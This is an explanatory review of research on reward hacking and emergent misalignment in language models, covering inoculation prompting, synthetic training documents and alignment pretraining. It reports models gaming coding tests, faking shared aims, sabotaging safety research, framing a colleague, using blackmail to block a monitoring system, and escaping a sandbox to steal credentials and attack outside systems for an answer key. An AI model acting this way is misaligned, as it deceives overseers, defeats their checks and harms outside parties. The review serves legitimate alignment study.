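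Most of the serious effects disappeared after realistic further training. After training that rewarded only correct formatting, Haiku models previously trained on documents about hacking tried to overwrite a programming test in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for models without the documents. After more realistic training, this rate fell to zero or within error of zero. Small differences in milder behaviour, such as telling users what they want to hear, sometimes remained, and tended to be larger after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because reinforcement learning uses the model's own responses, which the documents have already influenced, while supervised training uses responses written by others.

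In a further experiment, they started with models that had been trained on the documents and then given supervised training to be helpful. These models showed very little reward-seeking. They were then trained with reinforcement learning in a simple environment that encouraged reward hacking. All of them hacked more, but those trained on documents describing hacking by Claude showed much more reward-seeking afterwards. The documents therefore influenced what reinforcement learning strengthened, even though they had almost no visible effect before it. Part of the difference may still be in how the models explain their actions, since the documents also taught them a way of talking about reward.

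### Hacking in production environments

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, studied reward hacking in coding environments from the company's real training. As Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) describe in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, MacDiarmid's team gave a model knowledge of particular hacks, through synthetic documents or in the prompt, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where those hacks worked. The knowledge made hacking likely enough for the model to try it and earn a reward.

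Models that learned to hack then misbehaved in tests unrelated to the training tasks. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) lists pretending to share the developers' aims, sabotaging safety research and reasoning about harmful goals. Researchers call this spread from narrow training to broad misconduct emergent misalignment. Training rewarded only passing the coding tests, so the other behaviours must have changed through whatever they share with hacking inside the network.

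Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with Olmo and GPT-OSS models, whose weights are public. When the prompt didn't describe the hacks, models trained on the documents hacked very rarely before reinforcement learning, and the original models never did. Reinforcement learning made hacking common in both Olmo models, but neither GPT-OSS model learned to hack from the documents alone. When the prompt described the hacks, all four models learned to hack in most runs.

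The wider misconduct was much less consistent. In the runs that learned to hack from documents, the misalignment rate averaged 6% to 13% across the tests. Most of this came from one scenario in which the model could frame a colleague for misconduct, which one Olmo run did 65% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B changed little even after it learned to hack from the prompt. A model can therefore learn to cheat without becoming broadly misaligned. The starting model is one possible reason the replication's results differed from Anthropic's, but the training methods and environments also differed.

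Jose and Stastny found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They made the tests for 103 programming problems incorrect and used the prompt to describe ways to cheat. Misalignment rose at about the same point in training as hacking. It didn't rise in runs where the model never learned to hack, which suggests that the hacking itself, rather than reinforcement learning in general, was responsible.

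### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still learned to hack, but the misconduct didn't spread. Jose and Stastny got the same result. Models trained with permission to hack scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to hack.

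Both models learned to cheat for the same reward, yet permission made a difference to the other tests, so what cheating meant in context must have mattered too. Cheating without permission suggests that a model ignores what its users want, whereas a model that follows instructions would also cheat if it had permission.

The selection argument leads to the same prediction. Without permission to cheat, a wish to pass by any means earns more reward than a wish to follow instructions, so training reinforces it. With permission, both motives lead to cheating, so they earn the same reward. The persona account predicts the effect because cheating with permission is weak evidence of a bad character. The experiment supports both accounts but doesn't distinguish between them.

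The effects of permitting hacking also show why its frequency and motive should be measured separately. Permission tends to make hacking appear earlier in training, yet it reduced misalignment in both Jose and Stastny's experiment and Anthropic's. More frequent cheating in the first attempts evidently didn't lead to a worse motive in these experiments.

A less interesting explanation is that the model ties what it learns to the permission and behaves differently without it. Something like this happened in Countdown-Code, where Khalifa and colleagues told a model to exploit the loophole during training. When they removed the instruction for testing, cheating itself nearly disappeared. The model's motive may have stayed benign, or it may have learned to cheat only when told to. Testing for other misconduct with the permission still in the prompt would help separate these explanations.

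The replication by Golechha and colleagues didn't find a clear benefit. They trained Olmo-7B once with each of six prompts, and the highest misalignment on two of the tests came from models that had been allowed or encouraged to hack. They acknowledged that the low misalignment rates and wide error bars make this experiment hard to interpret. Anthropic found that in supervised training, the prompts that most encouraged a behaviour tended to work best as inoculation, but the relationship was noisy, and longer training sometimes weakened the effect.

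### Trying to change the meaning beforehand

Giving permission in a prompt changes the training itself. Jose and Stastny asked whether changing the model before the reward training could give the same protection. They wrote roughly 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix faults, trained Llama on them, and then repeated the reward training.

By ordinary tests, the model accepted the idea. It described hacking favourably, held to this view when challenged, and judged its own hacking attempts more kindly than the original model did. But after reinforcement learning it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Average misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across its four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across the five runs without documents or permission. Its average was also higher on all ten parts of the evaluation.

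The documents had raised the score on one of those parts before reinforcement learning began. In that scenario, the model could use blackmail to stop the company from installing a system that monitors it. The difference remained when that scenario was excluded. The documents also made the model learn to hack sooner, which gave it longer to practice. That probably doesn't explain the result, because both kinds of model ended up hacking in nearly every attempt, which leaves GRPO almost nothing to reinforce.

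The same method worked when the documents taught a new association. Jose and Stastny wrote about 19,000 documents claiming that reward hackers favor consequentialist answers to ethical questions, which judge an act by its results. After the model learned to hack, it gave such answers much more often. Neither the documents nor the reward training had much effect alone.

This experiment is one of the most direct tests of how the starting model affects what reward reinforces. The training tasks never rewarded any view about ethics, and the same reward training changed the model's ethical answers only when earlier training documents had linked those answers to hacking. The experiment involves expressed reasoning, not a goal the model pursues over many actions, but the mechanism could also apply to goals.

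Together, the two results suggest that documents can add an association more easily than override one. Pretraining has presumably already linked reward hacking with misconduct, and 200 million tokens of new text may be too little to undo that. The positive documents might even have strengthened the link by making the model think about hacking more. Jose and Stastny offer this as a hypothesis, and tested only one model and one set of coding problems. Their results are still good evidence that a model's stated opinion of an act poorly predicts what rewarding the act will do to the rest of its behaviour.

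### Text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI

Most text about AI misconduct reaches a model during ordinary pretraining, long before reward training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch to measure the influence of this text. They varied only the text about AI, either filtering much of it out or adding invented documents that made up about 1% of the training data. These documents described AI systems choosing well or badly in high-stakes situations.

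The models then answered questions in which an AI could choose an aligned action or a tempting misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. Half of the possible answers were therefore misaligned. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, in percent:

| Pretraining text about AI | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
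| Filtered web text | 31 | 22 |
| Ordinary text and badly behaved AI | 51 | 40 |
| Ordinary text and well-behaved AI | 9 | 6 |

Descriptions of good behaviour had a much larger effect than descriptions of bad behaviour, and the benefit extended to situations the added documents didn't cover. The experiments used single training runs. They also relied on short multiple-choice questions, so the results measure which action the model attributes to an AI assistant more than what it would do over a long task.

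The difference persisted after all the models received the same further training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained with text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the one trained with ordinary text. But the model trained with text about badly behaved AI also did better than the one trained with ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning about bad behaviour may make it easier to discourage in later training.

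These results don't show which motives reinforcement learning would strengthen, because the further training used only supervised learning and direct preference optimisation, which learns from fixed pairs of better and worse responses. Neither method rewards attempts the model generates during training, so a tendency from pretraining couldn't affect which attempts earned a reward.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* added the missing stage in March 2026. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. Each copy then received supervised training and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions, but no safety training.

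The three copies still differed in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, though by less than in the original study. On more realistic conversations, the copies trained on good and bad behaviour usually performed about the same, and both did at least as well as the third. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, such as programming problems it could pass only by cheating, the three copies' average scores didn't differ significantly. The documents changed the model's answers about situations like those they described, but had no consistent effect on its behaviour in other situations.

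The amount of text may partly explain this, since OpenAI used about 340 million tokens of documents. But Tice and colleagues got large effects in their base models from about 500 million tokens added near the end of pretraining, so the amount probably isn't the whole explanation. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may make questions of good behaviour more prominent to the model, which would explain why text about bad AI didn't make its conversations worse.

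Supervised examples may help a model apply what it has read. Anthropic reports that training a model on documents about its intended principles and then fine-tuning it on suitable responses reduced misconduct in agent tasks more than the fine-tuning alone. The advantage held at every amount of fine-tuning data tested, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. This shows that earlier text can change what a model learns from the same examples, though this experiment again did not use reinforcement learning.

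Starting tendencies could also matter because a model that understands it is in training may act to protect preferences it already has. Tice and colleagues suggest that starting with a model closer to the intended values might reduce this risk, but they didn't test this.

### A model that cheats when there is a grader

Large-scale reward hacking doesn't always lead to the general malice that emergent misalignment suggests. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of Anthropic's production environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks in these tests.

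The trained model often wrote that it wanted to satisfy the grader or get a high score. It appeared aligned where there was no clear grader and misconduct wouldn't earn a high score. The researchers also found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. These results fit a motive to score highly on the current task better than a generally malicious character. They can't show whether a different starting model would have developed the same motive, because the experiment changed the training, not the model's earlier history.

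Reinforcement learning can also improve general behaviour. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements across dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training hadn't covered. A starting model's tendencies are therefore not fixed, and rewarding general conduct directly may outweigh differences between starting models that survive training on mathematics and code.

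*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses synthetic documents to give copies of a model contrasting beliefs, in order to separate a wish for reward from other motives. For example, researchers could teach one copy that graders reward brief answers and another that they reward long ones. If the copies then write answers of different lengths for a user who has asked for neither, the reward they expect is probably influencing them. If both write what the user needs, a wish to please the grader is a less likely explanation.
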